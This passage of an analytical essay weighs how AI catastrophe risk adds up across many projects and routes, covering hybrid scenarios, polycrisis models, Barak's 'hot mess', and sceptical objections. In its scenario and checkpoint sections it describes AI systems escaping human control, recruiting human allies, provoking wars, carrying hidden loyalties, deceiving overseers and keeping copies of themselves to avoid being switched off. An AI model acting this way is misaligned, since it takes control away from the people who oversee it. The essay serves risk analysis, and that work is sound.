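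The 25% is much lower than simple repetition would suggest. If every project carried an independent 5.25% risk, the total would be 23.6% for five projects, 27.6% for six and 66% for 20, and the critic expects a very large number of projects. The total stays at 25% because the critic also expects developers to get better at alignment with practice, and to monitor their systems better with help from already aligned AI. Aligned AI might also be able to defeat a misaligned rival, though this is disputed. The critic thinks one condition may get slightly worse, since later systems may be more inclined to pursue goals. The outcomes of different projects also depend on many of the same facts, so they are far from independent.

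About four-fifths of the critic's 25% comes from projects after the first. This suggests that making sure the first AGI project goes well is not enough, because alignment methods that work at first could fail on more capable systems, and less careful developers could arrive after the leader has succeeded. The critic therefore wants more work on methods that still work as AI becomes more capable, and limits on how many organisations can build AGI.

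Christiano's estimates follow a similar pattern. According to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points coming from AI systems that humans build. The other 7 points must come from systems that humans don't build, presumably ones that earlier AI systems design. Nearly a third of the risk he estimated therefore comes after humans have safely built their last AI systems.

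These figures are personal judgements, and the critic says there isn't much evidence yet about how hard alignment is. Still, the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Anyone who thinks the first project is fairly safe should explain why later ones will be safe enough too.

### When the trials share a cause

The formula assumes that the risk on each occasion is independent. But many of the things that make one AI system dangerous would make others dangerous too, and uncertainty about those things is different from independent chance on each occasion.

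Suppose there will be 20 generations of AI, and that each seems to have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the total is 18.2%. But the 1% could be an average. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each generation carries a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that it is easy, in which case none carries any. Each generation still has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe as far as anyone can tell in advance. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the series is now

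$$0.1 \times (1-0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8\%$$

This is less than half as much, and however many generations follow, the total can never exceed 10%.

Survival is also evidence that alignment is easy. After ten generations without a catastrophe, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 10% to 3.7%, so the risk from the next generation falls from 1% to 0.37%, even though nobody has made AI any safer.

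They can learn this only from generations that could have caused a catastrophe. If a misaligned AI behaves well because it is too weak to take over, humanity has not passed a test. If the first 15 of 20 generations are like that, the series has only five trials, and the first 15 provide little evidence about the rest.

Whether varying risk helps or hurts depends on where the variation lies. Sotos writes that civilisation's chances get worse if $P$ varies around its average. This is right if the variation is between people, because the most dangerous people add more to the total than the least dangerous take away. It's wrong if the variation is doubt about a fact that affects everyone, such as whether a cheap way of killing most of humanity exists at all. The table shows three cases with 100 people, where each person's risk is 1% on average:

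| How the risk is spread | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 1% chance | 63.4% |
| Ten people have a 10% chance each, and the other 90 have none | 65.1% |
| 10% chance that everyone has a 10% chance, and 90% chance that nobody has any | 10.0% |

Even if many people have access to a dangerous technology, disaster isn't nearly certain if there is a good chance that the technology can't do what they want. Bostrom's hypothesis avoids this problem by assuming that a technology that can, which he calls a black ball, exists. Without that assumption, adding people can't raise the total risk above the chance that somebody invents one. A 10% risk would still be large, though, and if the technology does exist, extra people make an enormous difference.

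### When the risk falls fast enough

A danger that never goes away becomes almost certain in the end, however small it is. If each generation of AI always carries an independent 1% risk, humanity's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero. But if the risk falls from one generation to the next, the total may stop well short of certainty. The total can't be more than the sum of all the individual risks, so if that sum is limited, the total is limited too. In the table, each series starts at 1% and the generations are independent:

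| How the risk changes | After 20 generations | After 100 | If generations never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | Certain |
| Falls by 10% each time | 8.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each time | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 3.5% | 5.1% | Certain |

In the last row, the risk keeps falling forever, but the sum of the risks has no limit, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. This is more a mathematical curiosity than a reason for despair, because the total would take more than $10^{29}$ generations to reach 50%. The number of generations humanity will actually face matters more than what would happen over infinite time.

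The critic's estimates fit the second kind of series. If the first project has a 5.25% risk and each later one is about 18.5% less risky than the last, the total risk approaches 25% as the number of independent projects grows. This requires every project to be safer than the one before it, even if its developer has learned nothing from the leader.

The risk could also rise, because each generation is more capable than the last. If it started at 1% and grew by a tenth with each generation, the total risk over 20 generations would be about 44%. Whether safety methods improve faster than capabilities therefore matters more than how safe any one generation is. Ending the series would also limit the total, which is why Yudkowsky puts so much weight on a pivotal act that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. A permanent halt to more capable AI would do the same.

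### Assessing one model at a time

A developer that checks each new model separately can approve every one and still help create a large total risk. Suppose it accepts any model whose chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1%. Twenty models just under that limit would carry a combined risk of about 18% if their risks were independent. To keep the total below 1%, each model's risk would have to stay below about 0.05%. Five developers that each released two models a year would release 20 in two years, and none of them could tell from its own assessments how much risk the others were taking.

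Another method is to ask how much a new model adds to the help people can already get, but this can hide a gradual rise in risk. If every model makes a dangerous project 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the chance of success is 6.7 times what it was at the start. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing AI with the internet alone.

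Adding up the results of separate assessments would often overstate the danger. If two models could cause harm only through the same flaw, or only by helping the same few people, their risks overlap. New models also replace old ones, so a terrorist who switches to a better model would be counted twice. Some models may also strengthen defences. A sound estimate of the total would have to account for how long each model stays in use, which risks the models share, and what happens after somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight version. Assessors can't observe most of this just before a model is released.

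Trials of how much AI models help novices are slow compared with the pace of model releases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both became available to participants during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Such trials also need many participants to detect small effects. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold effect for a typical task, which would raise novices' success at the central tasks from 6.6% to 9.4%. A conventional trial would need roughly 3,000 participants, about 20 times as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A developer that releases several models a year could hardly repeat such a trial for each one.

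## The view that routes combine

An AI incident that falls well short of catastrophe can still leave the world less able to cope with the next one. Adding up the risks from many AI systems misses this effect because it treats each system as a separate chance of disaster. Some writers therefore think that existential catastrophe is more likely to come from several routes that each go part of the way than from one route alone. A catastrophe that needs elements of two or more routes is a *hybrid scenario*.

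### Small disruptions and a trigger

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a misaligned superintelligence. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that AI causes many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does very little by itself.

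She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads to connected parts, and grows as its effects feed back on one another. Beyond a critical threshold, even a modest shock can change the state of the whole system. A superintelligence would be a single source of disturbance connected to almost everything. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb their own part of society, and the harms interact and compound.

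She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust what they read. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

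The cyberattack matters less than the condition of the world it hits. A society with a stable economy and trusted institutions might have come through the same blackouts after a few terrible months. Of the four routes, misuse triggers the catastrophe, gradual erosion leaves society vulnerable to it, and competition between the blocs leads to the wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but the world economy recovered. The accumulative hypothesis also requires a collapse to be permanent, and interconnection alone doesn't explain why it would be.

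### Harms that make other harms worse

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises that interact, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether AI could cause one that ends in existential catastrophe. He starts by assuming away the usual ingredients of an AI takeover. Nobody dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has insatiable goals. His model then makes three claims:

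1. AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. These harms interact, so the total is much greater than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

The second claim is the distinctive one. Bales supports it by describing how some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can produce people who feel shut out of the elite and have enough popular support to destabilise the state. Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals, and repeated disasters can wear out people's willingness to respond at all. Rich people have the most power to act but the least reason to, because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder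 to agree on what the problems are.

Harms can also reinforce one another in a loop. In Bales's example, disinformation damages the working of society, which raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more susceptible to disinformation. How bad a loop gets depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose that each round of harm causes further harm equal to a fraction $g$ of the round before. If $g$ is below 1, the total is

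$$1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

times the original harm. The last column of this table shows what happens if resistance, regulation or repair takes 0.3 off $g$:

| $g$ | Total harm, as a multiple of the original | Total if something takes 0.3 off $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 5 |

A society at 0.8 and one at 0.95 might look much the same until something goes wrong, and then the second would suffer four times as much. This is a simple version of Kasirzadeh's point about thresholds. But the last column matters just as much. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues use only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people will resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power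 looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

Bales accepts that interactions can also reduce harm, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. He leaves these cases aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable because he claims only that a polycrisis is possible, but it means his argument gives little indication of how likely one is. Resistance might not help much either. *Why do we need social singularity?* itself predicts that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could come into conflict with people it has displaced, which could be another crisis.

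Bales thinks that a polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power, in a general loss of control to many competing AI systems, or in a takeover by AI. The last is surprising given his starting assumptions, but he argues that a takeover becomes easier in a society already in trouble. AI systems might already hold a lot of power on behalf of their owners, and people would be worse at noticing the danger and agreeing to act. An AI could then succeed with less ability than it would need today, and because the attempt would be less risky, even an AI with a fairly weak desire for power might try. The accumulative and decisive hypotheses are therefore compatible, since accumulated damage could make a decisive event more likely.

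### Barak's "hot mess"

In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, asked readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI had gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and to work out why. He gives five families of scenarios and says that they are not mutually exclusive:

- people use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack, or to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction;
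- misaligned AI escapes human control;
- a few people use AI to gain control of a democratic country;
- the balance of power shifts towards authoritarian countries;
- many factors combine into a "hot mess", with no single event or cause to blame.

If things do go badly, Barak guesses that it will be through a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War. None of the countries involved intended a four-year global conflict, but a number of structural factors and one immediate trigger produced it. He outlines how something similar might happen with AI:

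1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not.
2. Public opinion sours, so companies build fewer data centres and computing power becomes scarce.
3. Companies keep what they have for their most lucrative clients, which increases inequality.
4. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage.
5. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models. It also wants the computing power for itself.
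6. The best AI is now available only inside the laboratories, for AI research, and to national security agencies.
7. Rumours spread about its growing abilities, helped by one or two cases in which a misaligned internal model acts in the outside world without permission.
8. China gives up open-source models and begins a secret push for superintelligence.
9. Each side is driven by fear of the other, as in the race to build the hydrogen bomb.
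10. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

All four routes appear in this story, but none causes a catastrophe by itself. The job losses don't disempower anyone permanently, the terrorists don't kill millions, and the misaligned models don't take over. Restricting access to AI after the attack is a safety measure, but it is one of the most damaging steps because it helps start the secret race. More generally, Barak worries that controlling AI more tightly and distributing it more widely each reduce some risks and increase others.

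If each step had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole story would have about an 11% chance of happening. The true figure for any story this specific must be far lower, but some of the steps aren't necessary. For example, the attack might lead to restrictions even without the job losses. Barak also offers the story as one of many ways such factors could combine.

His guess that a hot mess is the most likely bad outcome is less striking than it sounds. He describes the category as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", so it includes any disaster that doesn't fit neatly elsewhere. He also counts outcomes short of existential catastrophe as bad, and his example ends just before a war that humanity might survive.

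The guess also depends on his relative optimism about the other families. Barak thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and that voters in a democracy would force their government to respond to widespread economic pain. He also thinks today's models have "bounded misalignment", meaning they may carry out a task badly or dishonestly but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. Somebody who agreed with Yudkowsky about alignment would expect misalignment to cause a catastrophe before the other problems had time to combine.

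### Four kinds of hybrid

A hybrid route occurs only if all of its elements are present. Removing one element may prevent catastrophe altogether or only lead to a different catastrophe.

An attempted coup could turn into an AI takeover if the plotters' AI had hidden aims of its own. If the AI couldn't have gained power unaided, a catastrophe would depend on the plotters but not on the hidden aims. An obedient AI would have left the plotters in charge, which might also be an existential catastrophe if their rule became global and permanent. In that case, solving alignment would only change who ended up with the power. The hidden aims might also come from a person, since a developer could make an AI secretly loyal to somebody. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits that look for such loyalties, and notes that many of the same precautions help against AI takeover.

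A simpler version needs no plot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards and telling it to survive and spread. Somebody has already tried something like this with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. This route requires both the release and an AI too capable for everyone else to stop.

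In another kind of hybrid, a misaligned AI recruits human allies. *AI Deception* (2023) distinguishes soft power, such as personalised persuasion and AI-led religions or media campaigns, from hard power, such as threats of violence or economic harm. Some people might side with AI without much persuasion. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) calls people who side with AI at others' expense "AI collaborationists", and includes specialists who make large amounts of money by replacing other people's livelihoods.

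This case requires misalignment, but it requires human allies only while the AI can't do enough in the physical world without them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI could hack robots to get a physical foothold, so this hybrid may become plain misalignment as robots improve. Until then, it may be hard to tell the two kinds of takeover apart. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that a misaligned AI that had used people to take over the United States might keep using them while it gathered more power. This makes it unclear which route such a catastrophe should count under.

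An AI incident, whether an accident, an attack, or a deliberate act by the AI, could also set off a war. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a scenario in which an AI begins its takeover by provoking a conflict between great powers. A war requires rivals who are ready to fight, and an existential catastrophe also requires weapons that can do permanent damage. If those conditions are in place, a different crisis could start the war instead. Had the assassination in Sarajevo failed in 1914, the alliances and armies would still have been there for the next crisis. Preventing AI incidents would therefore give rivals time to settle their differences, but the danger would remain if they didn't.

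Finally, gradual erosion could remove the institutions that would otherwise stop misuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, which could leave the AI, or whoever controls it, well placed to seize power. Barak adds that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may not be able to restrain a government that uses AI to act quickly.

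This hybrid requires both somebody who wants to misuse AI and institutions too weak to stop them. A large population nearly always includes somebody like that, so the outcome usually depends on the state of the institutions. But misuse is enough by itself if even healthy institutions couldn't stop the attack, as with the release of a cheap and extremely lethal pathogen.

### What hybrids add to the count

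A hybrid of several routes counts as a separate route, because it can happen even if no single route is completed. But it happens only if all of its necessary elements are present, so preventing any one of them stops it. Whether hybrids matter more than single routes depends on how much more common partial failures are than complete ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four routes has a 2% chance of running its full course and a 40% chance of going part of the way, independently of the others. The chance that at least one runs its full course is about 7.8%. The chance that none does but at least two go part of the way is about 49.7%. If more than 16% of these combinations ended in catastrophe, hybrids would be the bigger danger. If each route instead had a 10% chance of running its full course and a 30% chance of going part of the way, hybrids would be the smaller danger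 even if every combination were fatal.

Four routes can combine in eleven ways: six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together. As with Sotala's combinations, the overlap between them matters more than their number. Each route appears in seven of the eleven, so preventing even partial gradual erosion would remove seven hybrids.

But stopping a partial failure can be harder than stopping a complete one. Preventing an AI takeover is probably easier than preventing every serious AI accident, and preventing permanent disempowerment is probably easier than preventing mass unemployment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly argues that because people want AI that can do many kinds of work, most of the effort to manage the risk of worker displacement has to come later, when society is already absorbing the effects. Hybrids therefore offer many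 places to intervene, but intervening is hard at some of them.

### Whether anyone can test these accounts

Critics can object that accounts like these are too flexible to test. Almost any run of bad news could be the start of an accumulative catastrophe, and Barak himself says that a hot mess is unpredictable by nature. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which takes such risks seriously, acknowledges that they are harder to assess because they can build up without any one event clearly breaking a rule. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in a pathway needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the others. By that standard, Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 needs many arguments that nobody has yet made.

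Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that the world works this way and a simpler model would miss the danger. She wants regulators to monitor how disruptions compound across society, and researchers to simulate the process. But she acknowledges that there are no good methods yet for identifying when disruptions become critical, or for calculating how small risks combine. A simulation's results would also depend heavily on the assumed strength of the feedback, as the table of loops shows.

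A better reply is that parts of the hypothesis can be tested even if the whole can't. If AI is wearing down society's resilience, recovery from similar shocks should become slower or less complete. Researchers could measure how long markets take to settle after a crash, or how quickly hospitals reopen after a cyberattack. If recovery were still as fast after ten years of AI incidents, that would count against the accumulative hypothesis. Slower recovery would support the claim that resilience is falling, but not the claim that the eventual collapse would be permanent.

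Decisive scenarios are hard to test too, since nobody can run a trial of an AI takeover. But a laboratory can put a model in a situation where deceiving its overseers would help it and see whether it deceives them, while there is no equally direct experiment on a whole society.

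## The sceptical view: long chains and changing arguments

Sceptics make two main objections to the disjunctive case that are more basic than the difficulty of testing it. One is that every route is a long chain of steps, so several routes together may still add up to very little risk. The other is that whenever somebody rebuts one route, the people who believe in the danger move to another, so no criticism ever changes their conclusion.

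### Adding up long chains

Suppose that there are four independent routes with six steps each, and that every step has the same chance of following from the ones before it:

| Chance of each step | One route | At least one of four routes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 11.8% | 39.4% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.4% |

The total is small in the top row and large in the bottom row, though the chains are equally long. So a sceptic has to show both that each route has many steps and that those steps are doubtful.

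Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tries to do this for misalignment. She divides the usual argument into three claims about AI systems that are somewhat more capable than the most capable human:

1. Any such system will probably be goal-directed.
2. Its goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Systems like this will be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

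She then lists 16 gaps in the argument and describes what the world might look like if each one mattered. She thinks some of the gaps can probably be filled.

The first claim depends on what "goal-directed" means. An AI that always did whatever would best achieve its goal would have a reason to control everything that might help. But a system can reliably achieve a result without looking for every way to do so. Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do it. Companies might prefer systems closer to this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

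On the second claim, Grace points out that people's values differ, and that nobody thinks every such difference is a catastrophe. An AI's values would therefore only have to be close enough to human ones. She thinks they might be, because AI is good at learning complicated things from examples. AI image generators, for instance, almost never leave the nose off a face. A reader objected that people can check a face much more easily than they can check whether an AI has understood their values. An AI could also know what people value without wanting it. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that its real goals could then be almost anything.

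Her most interesting doubts are about the third claim. Grace argues that most human power comes from the knowledge and cooperation of whole societies, not from individual intelligence, the usual explanation for why humans dominate other species. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project had the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann and still took 100,000 people several years. So an AI a little smarter than any person might still be no match for a society, especially if the AI's owners kept the money it earned.

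This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system. It's much weaker if there are millions of AI systems that can share what they learn, because they could form something like a society of their own. Grace acknowledges that it's an open question how much AI labour there will be in total, and how much of it the systems would direct at their own goals.

Finally, Grace applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and they can do far more than any individual, yet hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. One could reply that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them. Grace argues that the case for AI risk should then include this difference as a premise. Its proponents would need to explain why people couldn't restrain AI in some similar way.

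She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. That seems fair, as long as nobody turns her list into a probability. If each of the 16 gaps independently had a 10% chance of defeating the argument, it would survive only 18.5% of the time. But several of the gaps are versions of the same doubt about whether individual intelligence brings much power. Counting them separately would understate the risk, just as counting the overlapping difficulties on Yudkowsky's list separately overstates it.

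Most of the gaps also concern only misalignment, and doubts about an AI's goals don't reduce the risk of a terrorist using an obedient AI. The sceptic gains more from doubting how far AI can surpass people, because that makes every route less likely.

### Checkpoints

Someone might accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous and still think that humanity would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from interviews, books and opinion pieces. They list five checkpoints where people could intervene:

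- deciding whether to build a superintelligence;
- keeping control of the energy, computer chips and other resources it needs;
- deciding whether to automate the economy completely;
- keeping it away from weapons of mass destruction;
- switching it off if it becomes a threat.

If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping the danger at each of five checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time.

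Swoboda and colleagues think that the last four checkpoints would do little good once a superintelligence existed. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build it, and stopping there requires people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. The danger may be hard to recognise because AI models sometimes gain abilities that their developers didn't predict. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where one of Swoboda's co-authors works, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined.

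This reply is convincing if the AI is far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, which is how Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence. If it were only slightly better, some of the later checkpoints might work. Their point about the first checkpoint doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because it concerns how people behave.

The checkpoints are also less useful against other routes. In gradual erosion, people could willingly automate the whole economy because each step looks sensible. In a coup, an obedient AI wouldn't resist being switched off, but the people able to switch it off would be using it to seize power.

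### How the arguments changed

People within the field have also raised the objection that believers keep changing their arguments. Garfinkel (2018) warned of "justification drift" in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them had become interested in AI. He said that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, that may be a sign of motivated reasoning.

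Garfinkel had several doubts about the classic story, in which one AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else and pursues a badly chosen goal. He found it unclear why progress should come in such a jump. In the story, people build a capable system and then give it a goal, whereas developers usually shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable. People had also already trained machines to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter. He still favoured more work on AI safety, because it was plausibly useful and he thought fewer than a hundred people were working on it with the very long term in mind.

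Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced the change in more detail. He started with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which focused on alignment, assumed a sudden jump in capabilities, and concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. The jump was essential to the argument because without it, no single AI would get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and developers could learn from weaker systems that tried to deceive them and failed.

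Later writers dropped parts of this argument. Christiano and Grace kept the focus on alignment without assuming a jump, and argued that human values might gradually lose their influence. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value, none of which depends on alignment. Adamczewski found that these newer arguments were less detailed, and that the harms unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. The conclusion therefore became weaker in some versions, as it should when a writer drops an important premise.

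In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo counted at least six distinct arguments for the same concern at a 2019 conference. He thought this was weak evidence against their quality and suggested three possible explanations. Newcomers drawn in by the old arguments might have replaced them with new ones, the original advocates might have changed their minds, or only the emphasis might have changed. An early advocate replied that many of the supposedly new arguments had been around from the start but nobody had written them up clearly.

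Justification drift is a criticism of a community, whose arguments can change even if no member's do. When Garfinkel invited questions about his criticisms in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one pessimist answered that the classic arguments had never fully captured their own reasons for worrying. Someone like that has not changed arguments. To show motivated reasoning, a critic needs to show that the same person gave up a reason and stayed just as confident.

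Variety isn't always a bad sign either. Ngo notes that people who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have had several quite different reasons, some of which would look silly now, and they would still have been right to worry. But he later decided that three of his six arguments and part of a fourth were facets of a single argument, and that he no longer considered a fifth an AI safety problem. That makes the field look less like it was drifting, but it also leaves fewer separate reasons for concern than his list suggested.

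### Whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning

People can also change their argument without noticing, by using one word in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this happens in the classic argument, which has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

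They argue that the first premise is about *general* intelligence, meaning human abilities taken much further, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of achieving a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow. If both are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, so a superintelligence presumably could too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it's unclear why the AI would escape human control, since programs that play Go much better than people are no threat to anyone.

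Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep its goal, however well it understands ethics. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips. Häggström leaves open some questions about whether objective moral truths exist.

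His reply seems to repair the argument's logic. A Go program is harmless because its abilities are narrow, whereas a system that was good at achieving goals in almost any situation might be very hard to control. But he assumes that the AI has one fixed final goal, which doesn't answer Grace's doubts about whether real systems will be like that. The orthogonality thesis can't settle this, because it only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people swap this weak claim for a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

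Müller and Cannon's criticism is also limited to one route. They accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage without being superintelligent. A defender who responded by pointing to misuse would not answer their criticism, but would raise a risk that still matters.

### When it is fair to move to another route

Somebody who has always claimed that at least one of four routes will lead to catastrophe doesn't have to give up the claim because one of them turns out to be closed. But they do have to become less confident. Suppose that, before an argument starts, they give misalignment a 20% chance, misuse 10%, and competition and gradual erosion 5% each, and that they treat the routes as independent. Their estimate should fall like this as a critic refutes one route after another:

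| Routes refuted so far | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Misalignment | 18.8% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 9.8% |
| Misalignment, misuse and competition | 5.0% |
| All four | 0% |

Few objections refute a route completely. If the critic only lowered misalignment from 20% to 8%, the total should fall to 25.3%.

A defender who accepts that misalignment is refuted but still puts the total at 35% must have raised the probability of another route. If only misuse was raised, it must have gone from 10% to 28%, although the critic has said nothing about misuse. A small rise might be reasonable, because people are more likely to succeed in misusing AI that obeys them. Suppose the defender had thought all along that misuse had a 12% chance if the misalignment route was closed and a 2% chance otherwise, which averages 10%. Refuting misalignment would then lower the total from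 36.5% to 20.6%, which is still a large drop. The defender should also be able to state this dependence in advance.

The same rule applies when a route survives criticism. If refuting the misalignment argument wouldn't lower someone's estimate of the risk, confirming the argument can't raise it. Their confidence must have another source, so they shouldn't present the misalignment argument as their reason.

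Defenders can also avoid refutation by using one route to support another. For instance, the argument that somebody else would always build a stronger, power-seeking AI makes misalignment depend on competition. This is legitimate, but if competition turns out to be less of a problem, the defender also has to lower the estimate for misalignment. Suppose the 20% for misalignment came from a 40% chance of a race between developers and a 50% chance that such a race would end in an AI takeover. If a critic showed that the chance of a race was only 10%, misalignment would fall to 5%, and the competition route would become less likely as well. A defender who treats the routes as separate whenever one is criticised counts the same premise twice.

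The hardest routes to criticise are those that nobody has described precisely, such as Barak's "hot mess" or the suggestion that lists should include "something we haven't thought of". Unknown routes should get some probability, since people rarely foresee everything, but the figure should be set before the argument begins. If a defender raises it from 3% to 15% after losing an argument about misuse, the increase is not based on evidence.

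Amodei's 2026 essay does fairly well by these standards. He preferred a more modest argument for misalignment than the classic one and drew a more modest conclusion from it. But he didn't give a probability for each route, so nobody can check how far his estimate moved. This is a common problem. Adamczewski asked people in the field to say which arguments actually motivate them, and without that record it's usually impossible to tell honest updating from evasion.

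The LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* is a less clear case. It compares the mood in 2023 with that in 2024 and 2025, and its section "Refurbishing the classic AI safety argument" sets out the old chain of argument from capable agents to human disempowerment. Repairing an argument is normal in research, but anyone who does it should be willing to lower their estimate of the risk if the repairs fail.

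### Sceptics can change their reasons too

Sceptics also have several reasons to fall back on. Someone might say that AI won't become very capable, that people could align it if it did, and that they could switch it off if they failed. This is a good argument, because any one of the three would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment. But the sceptic's estimate of the risk has to rise each time a reason fails. If each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the risk is 0.8%. It rises to 4% if one is wrong and to 20% if two are. A sceptic who gave up the first reason after seeing what new AI systems could do, and still put the risk at about 1%, would make the same mistake as the defender who stayed at 35%.

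Swoboda and colleagues found a sceptical argument that, like a vague route to catastrophe, is hard to refute. Some critics say that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as recklessness or greed, so it's enough to address those failings. One could object that researchers who each behave reasonably might still cause a catastrophe if their discoveries are dangerous together. The critics could answer that failing to notice this danger is a human failing too. But if every possible disaster counts as the result of a human failing, the claim is trivially true and gives no reason to expect safety.

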